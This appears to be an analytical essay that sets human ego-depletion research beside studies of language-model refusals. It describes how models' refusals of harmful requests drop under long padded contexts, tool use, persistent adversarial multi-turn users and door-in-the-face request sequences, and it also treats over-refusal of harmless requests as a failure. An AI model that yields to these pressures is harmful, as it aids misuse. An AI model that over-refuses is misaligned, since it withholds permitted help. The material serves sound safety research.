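Statistical methods can't recover unpublished studies, so psychologists collected new data. In a preregistered multi-laboratory study, the teams publish their procedure and analysis plan before collecting data, and all of them report whatever they find. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) recruited 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants for *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*. In the first task, participants responded to some letters on a computer and not others. Neuroskeptic reports in *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?* that 22 of the 23 laboratories expected at least a small effect. The pooled effect was d = 0.04, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

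Baumeister and his collaborator Kathleen Vohs objected to the task. They said that the organisers had rejected every established procedure because they needed one that ran on a computer and worked in any language, and that Baumeister, under pressure, had passed along one that was almost untested. Neuroskeptic grants that this complicates the result but doubts that the two would have questioned the task if the result had been positive. Baumeister adds that a reanalysis by Junhua Dang found depletion among the participants who found the task taxing. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because participants were randomly assigned to the hard or the easy task, but not to finding the hard one taxing. Those who did may have been more tired or less interested before they started.

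Vohs then led a replication with 3,531 people in 36 laboratories, using tasks that specialists in depletion had nominated (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*). In 20 laboratories, participants crossed out every letter "e" on a page and then either kept doing so or switched to a rule that depended on nearby vowels. Afterwards they traced figures, most of which were impossible to trace. In the other 16, participants wrote about a recent trip, with or without a ban on words containing "a" or "n", and then estimated quantities such as the number of seeds in a watermelon.

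The effect size was d = 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. Participants who had followed the harder crossing-out rule worked on the figures for an average of more than 16 minutes, about 27 seconds less than the other participants. In the 1998 experiment, the radish eaters lasted less than half as long as the others.

The effort ratings are awkward for the theory. Participants rated writing under the ban as far harder than ordinary writing (d = 3.09), while ratings for the two crossing-out rules differed much less (d = 0.46). If felt effort drains willpower, the writers should have shown the larger drop, but their effect was 0.01, against 0.12 for the crossing-out group. The gap could be chance, and the second tasks differed too. A defender of the theory can also point out that the harder tasks made people only slightly more tired (d = 0.24), and that depletion was larger among those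 who reported more fatigue, although Vohs and colleagues call that analysis exploratory. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, treat the study as inconclusive.

Baumeister complains that an editor made the team feature the failed analysis and bury the successful one, but the published abstract reports both. The successful analysis added back the 30% of participants whom the team had excluded under rules fixed in advance, and its effect size was 0.08.

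Dang, Barker and colleagues (2021), in *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect*, tried a third pair of tasks with 1,775 people in 12 laboratories. Participants first named the ink colour of colour words, which mostly clashed with the ink in one group and always matched it in the other. Then a sign flashed on one side of the screen, and they had to look to the other side to identify a letter. The group that had seen mostly clashing words made slightly more errors on this second task (d = 0.10, interval 0.01 to 0.19). Dang and colleagues calculated that detecting an effect this small takes 1,571 people per group. They suspected that most depletion tasks, at under ten minutes, are too short.

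### Forty minutes instead of five

Dang, Xiao and colleagues tested that suspicion in *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (2025). Across 14 samples, 2,078 participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on the task of looking away from a flash. They then did a go/no-go task, in which they had to press a key for most signals and hold back for a few. This time the effect was 0.31 to 0.35, with almost no variation between samples.

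| Test | Size | d | 95% interval | Chance that a depleted person does worse than a control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 meta-analysis | 198 tests | 0.62 | 0.57 to 0.67 | 67% |
| The same tests, corrected by Carter and McCullough | 198 tests | −0.10 | −0.23 to 0.02 | 47% |
| Hagger and colleagues, 2016 | 2,141 people | 0.04 | −0.07 to 0.15 | 51% |
| Vohs and colleagues, 2021 | 3,531 people, before exclusions | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 | 52% |
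| Dang and colleagues, 2021 | 1,775 people | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.19 | 53% |
| Dang and colleagues, 2025 (30–40 minutes) | 2,078 people | 0.31 to 0.35 | not given in the abstract | 59–60% |

For brief tasks, these results don't show that the effect is zero. Vohs and colleagues found their data 4.4 times more likely under "no effect" than under the alternative, but the alternative was an effect of around 0.30. That comparison counts heavily against a medium effect but hardly at all against one of 0.06. The three replications do rule out anything near 0.62. Even at the highest of their upper limits, 0.19, a depleted person would do worse than a control only 55% of the time. That effect is too small to support a theory meant to explain why people break diets and lose their tempers after a few minutes of restraint.

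Both sides accept the result of the long version of the experiment. Baumeister thinks it should settle the case. Inzlicht, a critic of the theory, writes in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue* that the result is about as convincing as any in psychology, but that it shows ordinary mental fatigue, which researchers have studied for more than a century. He adds that it does not support the thousand or so earlier studies, which used tasks too weak to produce the effect. Baumeister now also calls depletion a kind of fatigue, so the remaining dispute is largely about the name and who was right in 2010. Inzlicht has the better case on who was right, because *Revisiting Ego Depletion* confirms that long effort impairs control, while the earlier studies mostly relied on short effort.

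Depletion also may not grow steadily with time. *Ego Does Not Deplete over Time* tested this prediction in an online experiment and did not confirm it.

For refusals, the effects of fatigue matter more than its name. In the original theory, depleted people are unable to exert control. But Baumeister found that they performed well again if he offered them a good enough incentive, and a 2024 review, *Self-control and limited willpower*, accordingly emphasises conserving energy over running out of it. Inzlicht has long argued that tired people are unwilling rather than unable to exert control. The two positions are now hard to tell apart by behaviour, because both predict that restraint drops after long effort and returns when enough is at stake.

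*Strong Effort Manipulations Reduce Response Caution* used a drift-diffusion model to analyze decisions in four preregistered studies with 686 people. The model treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence, which grows at an average rate v until it reaches a boundary at +a or −a and triggers a response. With noise s, the chance of an error is 1/(1 + exp(2av/s²)). Lowering either the boundary or the rate produces more errors, but a lower boundary makes answers faster while a lower rate makes them slower, so response times can distinguish the two. Hard mental work lowered the boundary, so people answered with less evidence. A tired person may therefore fail to hold back because they answer too soon, rather than because a temptation overpowered them.

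The closest everyday parallel to a language model's refusal is a doctor refusing to prescribe unnecessary antibiotics. Baumeister and Inzlicht both cite evidence that doctors prescribe more of them late in the day than early on, which Baumeister describes as giving in to patients' demands. Hours of work seem to make doctors more likely to give in, even though they know the rule. But this evidence is observational, and doctors who are running late may give in to avoid a long argument, not because their willpower is depleted.

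### Honest people and temptation

Most laboratory depletion tasks, such as crossing out only certain "e"s in a text, involve no temptation. Experiments on honesty do, and they raise the possibility, which depletion theory leaves out, that people who behave well have nothing to resist.

Greene and Paxton (2009), in *Patterns of neural activity associated with honest and dishonest moral decisions*, distinguish the "Will" hypothesis, that honesty comes from actively resisting temptation, from the "Grace" hypothesis, that it comes from not being tempted. In their experiment, described in Diagnostic Imaging's *fMRI proves honest people don't even think about lying*, 35 people in a brain scanner predicted computerised coin flips, winning money when they were right and losing it when they were wrong. In some rounds they recorded each prediction beforehand. In others they only reported afterwards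 whether they had been right, so they could cheat.

The experimenters can't observe individual lies in this task, so they infer cheating from implausibly high accuracy. An honest person guessing 100 coin flips has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of getting 80 or more right. Honest participants showed no extra activity in brain regions associated with control when they passed up a chance to cheat, which fits the Grace hypothesis. *Brain activity accociated with honest and dishonest decisions* (Bownds, 2009) relays from the study's abstract that dishonest participants did show extra activity in these regions, both when they chose to cheat and when they refrained.

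National Geographic's *Will vs. Grace* asks whether the second finding supports the Will hypothesis after all, since people willing to lie seemed to use control when they told the truth. Greene and Paxton answer that Grace applies only to consistently honest people. The article expresses uncertainty about this distinction. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes Grace a claim about a kind of person rather than about honesty in general. Greene also told the Harvard Gazette (2009) that the result might not hold in every situation.

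The experiment has two further weaknesses. A reported win may be a lie or a lucky guess, so the brain activity labelled "dishonest" comes from both. The honest group was also small, so extra activity in it could have gone undetected.

Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2020), in *Cognitive Control Increases Honesty in Cheaters but Cheating in Those Who Are Honest*, avoided the first weakness by using a task that reveals cheating on each trial. On trials with more activity in brain regions linked to cognitive control, frequent cheaters were more likely to be honest, while generally honest people were more likely to cheat. On this account, control helps people depart from what they usually do, whether that is cheating or being honest.

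This brain-scan evidence is correlational, and activity in a control region is only a rough sign of effort. Still, the idea would explain a lot. If control works against each person's default, taking it away should make honest people more honest and cheats more dishonest. An experiment on a mixed group could then find no average effect even though the load had changed nearly everyone's behavior.

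### Averages that may hide opposite effects

*Altruism, Fast and Slow?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens, 2018) pooled 55 experiments in which 10,898 people divided real money between themselves and a stranger or charity. The experimenters tried to make some participants rely on intuition, using mental load, time pressure, depletion or written prompts. The overall effect was −0.03, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.03, so relying on intuition had no clear average effect on generosity. The depletion experiments alone gave −0.07, which was also within the range of chance.

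In 12 of the 55 experiments, however, the interval excluded zero, eight times towards selfishness and four times towards generosity. If intuition never mattered, chance would produce about three such results. Selective publication may explain some of the excess, but we would also expect an excess if people's defaults differ.

Fromell and colleagues designed an experiment that does not depend on knowing whether selfishness or generosity is the default. They reasoned that in either case, choosing between one's own gain and someone else's should create a conflict between the two processes and use up willpower. They therefore reversed the usual order and measured depletion after the choices. One group made choices that benefited either themselves or another person, while a second group made choices in which the two interests coincided. Both groups then named ink colours and performed about equally,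 and Fromell and colleagues conclude that giving involves no such conflict. However, the design relies on a short task causing measurable depletion, and replications have since shown that short tasks barely do, so the groups would have performed about equally even if the conflict were real.

The results are clearer for punishing cheats. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) had people play a game in which two players each chose to cooperate with or exploit the other, and could then pay to reduce the other's earnings. Moral punishment, in which someone who cooperated punishes someone who didn't, was less common under time pressure and more common after a pause for thought. People who considered their own interests also punished less than those who considered fairness.

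Their measure would be useful for studying refusals because it separates punishment aimed at exploiters from a general urge to punish. Cooperators punish exploiters with probability P + (1 − P)b, where P is the probability of moral punishment and b is the probability of punishing for no particular reason. They estimate b from how often cooperators punish fellow cooperators. If people punish 60% of exploiters and 10% of cooperators, P is (0.6 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.56. If under load they still punish 60% of exploiters but now punish 30% of cooperators, P falls to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

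In an earlier experiment from the same group, a distracting second task caused this kind of change. It lowered P and raised b, so people punished less purposefully. A model under load could change in the same way, but a test would need to include harmless requests to detect it.

### Habits when willpower is low

Habit research predicts that some good behaviour survives strain. Neal, Wood and Drolet (2013), in *How Do People Adhere to Goals When Willpower Is Low?*, reasoned that a habit needs no willpower because the surroundings trigger it, whereas departing from a habit does. Low willpower should then strengthen habits, good or bad. In one of their five studies, students stuck more closely to their routines during exams. Students who usually ate a healthy breakfast ate one even more often, and those who usually ate pastries also ate them more often.

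Galla and Duckworth (2015), in *More Than Resisting Temptation*, tested whether habits help explain why people who score high on self-control questionnaires do better at school and exercise more, yet report struggling less with temptation. Across six studies with 2,274 participants, habits statistically accounted for part of the benefit. That part equals a × b, where a is the strength of the link from self-control to habit, and b is the strength of the link from habit to the outcome with self-control held constant. On this view, people with good self-control seldom need to use it because they have made doing the right thing routine.

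The first paper's laboratory results are hard to reconcile with the replications. The experiments tried to deplete people and then looked for stronger habits, but if such procedures hardly deplete anyone, it isn't clear what strengthened the habits. The exam study is less exposed to this problem, since weeks of revision look more like the long effort that did produce an effect in 2025. However, exams also leave less time for planning breakfast, which would favour routine without any loss of willpower. Galla and Duckworth's result doesn't depend on depletion, but it is correlational. An orderly home could give a teenager both self-control and good study habits, which would make a × b positive even if the habits had no effect.

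Neither paper used the devaluation test, so a student who eats porridge every morning of exam week may still want porridge. Both papers studied habits in the everyday sense of regular, low-effort behaviour. Evidence that such behaviour continues under strain doesn't show that it would continue if the person no longer wanted the outcome.

### Opposed predictions for refusals

| Account | Effect of strain on people | Corresponding prediction for a model |
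|---|---|---|
| Limited willpower | Restraint weakens, even if the earlier effort was unrelated | Refusals fall after long, demanding work of any kind |
| Fatigue as unwillingness | Restraint weakens unless enough is at stake | Refusals of minor harms fall; refusals of grave ones hold |
| Greene's theory | The prohibition on harm holds, and people make fewer justified exceptions | Refusals hold and over-refusals rise |
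| Habit | Routine behaviour holds or strengthens, good or bad | Refusals of familiar requests hold, including the mistaken ones |
| Control against the default | People fall back on what they usually do | Models that refuse by default refuse more; models that comply by default comply more |

The human evidence supports some of these rows better than others. Restraint weakens by about a third of a standard deviation after half an hour or more of hard mental work. This gives the first two rows some support, but no evidence so far clearly distinguishes between them. The evidence that restraint can hold is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests, because Rehren's pooled data show almost no effect of load on moral judgment in either direction, and the habit studies have the problems just described.

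Applying the first row to models requires an extra assumption. Hard work changes the state of a person's brain, but a model's weights stay the same no matter how many requests it has handled, and within a conversation only the text so far carries over.

The last row suggests a comparison that no experimenter could make with people. Researchers can give the same borderline requests, under the same load, to two versions of one model, one with light safety training that tends to comply and one with heavy training that tends to refuse. If willpower is the right analogy, both should refuse less under load. If load instead removes whatever works against the default, the lightly trained version should refuse less and the heavily trained version should refuse more, and averaging the two could hide the effect.

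## Refusal when a model has a second task or a long context

Someone who answers a question while remembering a string of digits has to split limited attention between the two. This kind of load has no obvious equivalent in a language model. A transformer passes every token (a word or piece of a word) through the same layers, so it does as much computation for an easy token as for a hard one, apart from the extra computation that a longer text requires. Whether load weakens refusals therefore depends on what, if anything, counts as load for a transformer.

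### What a transformer can run short of

One candidate is attention, which a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens while processing the current one. The network gives each earlier token i a relevance score sᵢ, and that token's share of attention is exp(sᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), so the shares always add up to one. Suppose a single word reveals that a request is harmful and scores five points higher than every other token. Among 100 other tokens it gets 60% of the attention, and among 10,000 it gets 1.5%. Real networks run many attention operations in parallel and can score an important word much higher than this, so a long context can reduce attention to a harmful request but doesn't necessarily do so.

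Another candidate is the reasoning trace. A reasoning model does more computation by writing more text before it answers, and it may stop early or reach a length limit. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models hard mathematics and science questions, either alone, with a second problem, after an unrelated exchange, or after a long passage of Shakespeare. The added material shortened the traces by up to 74%, mostly because the models wrote less after reaching a first answer, when they usually check their work.

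The team then took reasoning traces that one model had written with added material in its context, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model continue them. It finished reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with no added text in the context and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare, though the reasoning up to that point was identical. This resembles the lower response boundary seen in people after hard mental work, when they answer with less evidence. But fatigue doesn't explain the model's behavior, since it goes back to checking once the Shakespeare is removed.

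Models don't always lose accuracy when their reasoning traces get shorter. On the science questions, adding an earlier exchange shortened Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning by 74% but lowered its score by less than one percentage point. Adding Shakespeare text shortened gpt-oss-120b's reasoning by about two thirds and lowered its score by 21 points. Training a smaller model to keep its traces near full length didn't fully protect its accuracy, so the added text must also lower accuracy in some way other than shortening the reasoning.

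Competition between simultaneous tasks therefore has a counterpart in a transformer, but fatigue has none. Since only text carries over from an earlier task, deleting that text undoes the effect completely. This makes it hard to copy the sequential experiments on ego depletion. For a model, a finished task that stays in the conversation is still a concurrent load. (A long conversation with a persistent user adds arguments as well as load.)

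Adapala (2025), in *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, names both kinds of interference. "Context saturation" is the harm done by irrelevant text, and "attentional residue" is the lingering effect of an earlier task. The supporting evidence is weak. Two of the five models answered every question wrongly even without load, so their accuracy could not fall further. Gemini 2.0 Flash started at 85% and declined only slightly as irrelevant text increased.

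We also can't infer a model's capacity from its context window, the maximum length of text it accepts. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items in a row. Counting broke down at 50 items or fewer in half of the measurements, and at 627 in the best one. Between the earliest and latest models, the typical context window grew about 80-fold, but the typical counting limit grew only 1.6-fold.

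### Second tasks on harmless work

If load can affect refusals, a second task should also disrupt tasks unrelated to safety. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave three models formatting rules, such as writing in capitals or ending with a set phrase, along with extra questions. The models followed 86% to 89% of the rules without extra work, but only 67% to 72% when they also had to solve five arithmetic word problems.

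The rules also interfered with the arithmetic. On a single problem, adding a formatting rule lowered o4-mini's accuracy from 93% to 86%. Mittal's most striking figure, a fall from 93% to 27%, compares a single problem without a rule to three chained problems with one, and there is no baseline for the chained problems without a rule. Mittal also capped o4-mini's output at 2,048 tokens, including its reasoning, so it may have run out of tokens. That doesn't explain why it did better on five problems (54%) than on three.

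A reminder restored compliance with the rules to between 90% and 100%. However, the prompts with the reminder also omitted the writing task that had originally come with each rule, so part of the recovery may come from the models having less to do.

Dai and Fan provide a stricter test because they calibrated the load and controlled for length. They had two models count items while doing a second task, such as applying a rule to a grid of digits, set at 60% of the model's own limit for that rule. The control conditions replaced the second task with either a grid with its answer already printed or a reading question, both matched for length. They ran each condition five times.

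The controls left the counting limit at 90% to 103% of its normal value. Following a chain of pointers, where each entry gives the location of the next, reduced Claude Sonnet 5's limit to 67%. The grid rule reduced Gemini 3.7 Flash's limit to 81%, but a control of the same length reduced it to 91%, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. In single runs, another task lowered the limit by 36% in one model and 28% in the other, but over five runs it lowered it no more than the controls did. Claude Sonnet 5 kept its count fairly well under the grid rule but solved only 65% of the grids, so measuring only the counting would have missed much of the interference.

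This is good evidence for interference in one model with one kind of load. Dai and Fan say it can't show whether the two tasks draw on a common resource or interfere with each other for some other reason.

Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, mixed sums into sentences, so that a number or symbol followed each word. Some sentences were plausible, such as "The bartender blended the cocktail", and others reversed the roles. The models answered a question about each sentence in one of three conditions: with no sums, with sums they could ignore, or with sums they had to solve. The second condition helps separate the effect of the interrupted text from the effect of solving the sums.

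Three of the seven models (GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini) made more mistakes on implausible sentences when they had to solve the sums than when they could ignore them. They tended to read the sentence as if the bartender had done the blending. The other four did about as badly in both conditions, so for them the mere presence of the sums accounts for the effect. In a small human sample, the gap between plausible and implausible sentences was 6.4 points with sums to solve, 3.5 with sums to ignore and 2.5 without sums.

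A similar shift could make a model refuse more harmless requests and answer more harmful ones. A model that relies more on what words usually mean together may mistake the shop owner's question about shoplifting for a thief's, and may miss a harm described in ordinary words. Refusals could then become more habit-like under load even if they weren't habitual without it.

In Mittal's study, rules about the end of a reply lost the most under load, up to 50 points, while rules against using commas or certain words held up almost perfectly. Mittal suggests that a model can apply a prohibition at every token but has to remember a closing phrase until the end. This would be encouraging for refusals, which are also a kind of holding back, but the study had only six test items for each type of rule.

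Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found the reverse in long conversations. Gamage gave models a file of formatting rules while they worked on a software fault, and later asked them for a report. With 20 extra tool descriptions in the context, Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, yet it included a required incident number every time. Two of the three other models with detailed data showed the same gap between bans and requirements, while Gemma 4 31B kept to nearly all the rules.

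The results may conflict because a required phrase appears in all the model's earlier replies, so the model can copy it without going back to the rule. A model told to avoid bullet points has nothing similar to copy. Mittal tested single replies, so there were no earlier replies to copy from under either kind of rule. Gamage's contexts were also far longer, though length may not be the main cause. When Gamage replaced the tool descriptions with neutral ones of similar length in two other models, most of the harm disappeared.

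Both studies tested formatting, so the comparison with refusals is loose. A formatting rule exists only in the context, while training builds refusals into the weights. A long context could still weaken the effect of the request that triggers a refusal.

### Longer contexts and tool use

Emura and Sugawara cite studies of attacks reporting that refusals drop when a harmful request sits inside a demanding task. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether context length affects refusals without an attack. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, such as fraud, and harmless tasks for comparison, which models carry out with simulated tools. They chose the easiest version of its 44 public tasks, which gives step-by-step instructions, so that a failure would be unlikely to come from poor planning.

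The team then added up to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after each task. The padding was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles or descriptions of other tasks. The table gives the results for random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Refusal of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
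| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% (see below) | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the model's length limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high, with padding up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tested |

It is unclear how far Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell. Hadeliya and colleagues report a rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens in their abstract, but in their results section they describe it as half of the original 80%, which would be about 40%. The rate fell in either case, while GPT-4.1-nano's rose, so context length does not affect refusals the same way in every model.

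Neither change is good evidence about self-control, because both models were also losing the ability to do the tasks. Grok 4 Fast's performance on harmless tasks collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. Its harmful output collapsed too, so it was refusing less without doing more harm. GPT-4.1-nano's refusals could come from confusion, since a model that can no longer follow its task may reply that it can't help. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. With 800,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano refused less than at 200,000 and performed even worse.

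The direction of the changes also counts against the idea that load makes a model fall back on its default. Without padding, GPT-4.1-nano nearly always complied and Grok 4 Fast mostly refused. If load had strengthened these tendencies, GPT-4.1-nano should have complied even more and Grok 4 Fast should have refused even more. Instead, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate moved towards the middle, and so did Grok 4 Fast's if the 40% figure is right. More random answers would produce this shift.

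Some refusals came only after the model had used a tool. These were a small share overall, but in Grok 4 Fast the share grew with longer padding. A long context may delay a model in recognizing harm. However, the first step of a harmful task, such as searching for information, can look innocent, so a model may reasonably refuse only when it reaches the harmful step.

In GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, performance on harmful tasks declined less when the padding came before the task than when it came after. The amount of text was the same, so the distance between the instruction and the work seems to matter in addition to total length.

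These results come from only 44 tasks and four older models. With so few tasks, 5% is about two refusals and 40% about eighteen. Hadeliya and colleagues also reached the models through outside services, whose own safety filters may have produced some of the refusals. Results also varied by model in *LongSafety* (2025), a benchmark by Lu, Cheng and colleagues that tested 16 models on long-context tasks. Most gave safe responses less than 55% of the time, and longer inputs raised the risk more in some models than in others.

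Newer models show a smaller but more consistent effect when they use tools. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models harmful requests with an image in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*. When the models had tools for tasks such as zooming in or reading text, every model's rate of failing to refuse rose, by 5.7 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 20.8% to 25.5%, and GPT-5.4's from 14.6% to 16.8%.

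Takehi and colleagues attribute part of this to "context dilution", in which the request loses influence as tool results pile up. As evidence, they report that among requests the model had refused without tools, failures rose with the number of tool calls. But the models controlled how many tool calls they made, and a model that recognises a harmful request can refuse at once without making any. Many calls may therefore result from a failure to recognise the harm rather than cause it.

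Two of the paper's other experiments are more convincing. One compared a working zoom tool with a fake one that only returned the original image. The models failed about equally often with both (34.0% and 34.2%), so the tool's output made little difference. The other experiment repeated the request and image just before the final answer, which lowered the failure rate by 7.6%. This fits the dilution account, although repeating a harmful request may also make a model more likely to treat it as harmful.

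### Permissive or unable to tell the difference

Even a clean fall in refusals could mean either that the model has become more willing to help with everything or that it has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities.

The theory assumes that each request produces some level of apparent harm inside the model. These levels vary from request to request along a normal curve, with a higher average for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The model refuses when the level is above a threshold. Let H be the share of harmful requests it refuses and F the share of harmless ones, and let z be the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Then

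d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

The first quantity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so it measures how well refusals discriminate. The second, c, is the position of the threshold, with zero halfway between the averages. A positive value means a more permissive model, and a negative value means a stricter one. The following numbers are invented.

| Invented case | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
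|---|---|---|---|---|
| No load | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Load makes the model more permissive | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 0.76 |
| Load impairs discrimination | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Refusals hold while over-refusals rise | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |

The second and third cases have the same refusal rate for harmful requests. In the second, the model distinguishes the two kinds of request as well as it did without load but needs stronger signs of harm before it refuses, as we would expect if load weakened the decision to refuse but not the recognition of harm. In the third, the threshold for refusing is unchanged, but the model confuses the two kinds of request much more often. In the last case, testing only harmful requests would show no effect of load.

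A refusal rate alone can't show whether the threshold c or d′ changed, because combining the two formulas gives z(H) = d′/2 − c, which is one equation with two unknowns. GPT-4.1-nano's rise from 5% to 40% raises z(H) by 1.39. Lowering c by 1.39, increasing d′ by 2.78, or many combinations of the two would produce that rise. Takehi and colleagues tested no harmless requests, so their results have the same ambiguity.

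Even d′ doesn't identify the cause of a change. Suppose that under load a model loses track of half of all requests and refuses half of those at random. On the rest, it still refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. Its overall refusal rates are then 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% for harmful requests and 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30% for harmless ones, as in the third case. The model discriminates as well as before on the requests it kept track of, but its overall rates are the same as if discrimination had weakened on all requests. A comprehension check under the same load could distinguish these two causes.

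Both patterns occur in real models, and a blank image can produce either. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added a plain white image to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. They tested 17 models, some with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. The image clearly moved the threshold in 17 settings, making the model stricter in 10 and more permissive in 7.

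In MiMo-VL-7B with reasoning on, the blank image lowered refusals of harmful requests from 90.7% to 71.0% and refusals of harmless requests from 22.9% to 3.0%. The model became more permissive but no worse at telling the two kinds of request apart, as d′ rose from about 2.1 to 2.4. In Pixtral-12B, refusals of harmful requests fell from 48.2% to 23.8%, while refusals of harmless ones barely changed (3.6% to 4.2%). Its d′ fell from about 1.8 to 1.0, so this model did become worse at telling them apart.

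In another condition, Zhang and colleagues used neutral filler text, which, like a blank image, gives a model no task to do. The filler made Gemma-3-12B much stricter and MiMo-VL-7B with reasoning off much more permissive. A change in refusals under a second task may therefore have nothing to do with the work the task requires. The difference between GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast may arise partly because a longer context moves their refusal thresholds in opposite directions. Experiments on refusal under load need a control like Emura and Sugawara's, which includes the same added material but no work to do.

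Experiments also need to control for the wording of the added task. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, varied the general instructions that 13 models received before a request. Average response bias (c) was 0.55 with instructions that stressed answering and 0.30 with instructions that stressed refusing. It was higher with the answering instructions in all 13 models, though the three most advanced were tested on only 28 to 30 requests. Effects on discriminability (d′) were smaller and less consistent. A second task usually comes with an instruction to complete it, and that instruction alone could make a model more likely to answer whatever else is in the prompt.

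## Refusal under repeated requests in long conversations

Models become less likely to refuse over long conversations. OpenAI reported in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. We would expect refusals to fall as a user kept asking if refusing drew on something like willpower, but the fall doesn't show that refusing has used anything up.

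### How the rate of safe replies falls

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tracked the decline over much longer conversations than most tests use. They gave three open models two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe. Depth counts the messages from both sides after the opening request, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st.

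In the short conversations, each side wrote two alternative messages at every turn, and the team followed every branch to depth 11. Each run produced 2,048 complete conversations, and the team did ten runs with different random seeds for each model and request. Branching would be impossible at depth 101, the length of the long conversations, so the team sampled 50 unbranched conversations on each of 50 seeds.

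| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at depth 11 | Safe at depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline comes early. It begins around depth 3 or 4, and the average of the six rows falls from 96% to 49% by the sixth reply. Over the next 45 replies, the average falls only about 19 more points.

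Later in the conversations, the classifier rated more of the user's messages safe but fewer of the model's replies safe, so the messages weren't simply becoming more blatant. Salmani and Lewis conclude that the latest message alone doesn't determine the reply, though they grant that a user can still pursue a harmful aim with a mild-sounding message.

The evidence shows that a safe first reply doesn't guarantee safe later ones. But it covers only two requests and relies on one classifier, whose labels may depend on the conversation so far. It also includes no harmless requests for comparison, so the models may have become more permissive or worse at recognising harm.

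### A large request, then a smaller one

In those conversations, the pressure, the length and the number of earlier replies from the model all increased together. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, used conversations of only two turns, which makes the effect of a single earlier refusal easier to see. In the door-in-the-face technique, which comes from research on persuasion, someone makes a large request, gets turned down, and then asks for something smaller.

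Jordan wrote 60 small requests, each asking for one negative opinion about a type of institution, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. Each also had a large version, which asked for a ranking of every institution of that type, presented as objective fact. Nine models received each small request ten times in each of four conditions: on its own, after a harmless factual question on the same topic, after an unrelated large request, and after its own large version. Two other models judged whether the final reply complied.

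| Model | Complied when asked directly | Change after a harmless question (points) | Change after an unrelated large request (points) | Change after the larger version (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | −18.5 | +16.8 | +36.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | −3.7 | +0.3 | +13.7 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | −6.2 | +10.7 | +25.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | −15.6 | −6.5 | +16.7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | −29.5 | −30.5 | −16.0 |
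| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | −17.8 | −23.8 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | −34.5 | −12.8 | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | −24.0 | −25.8 | −23.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | −10.5 | −11.8 | −2.2 |

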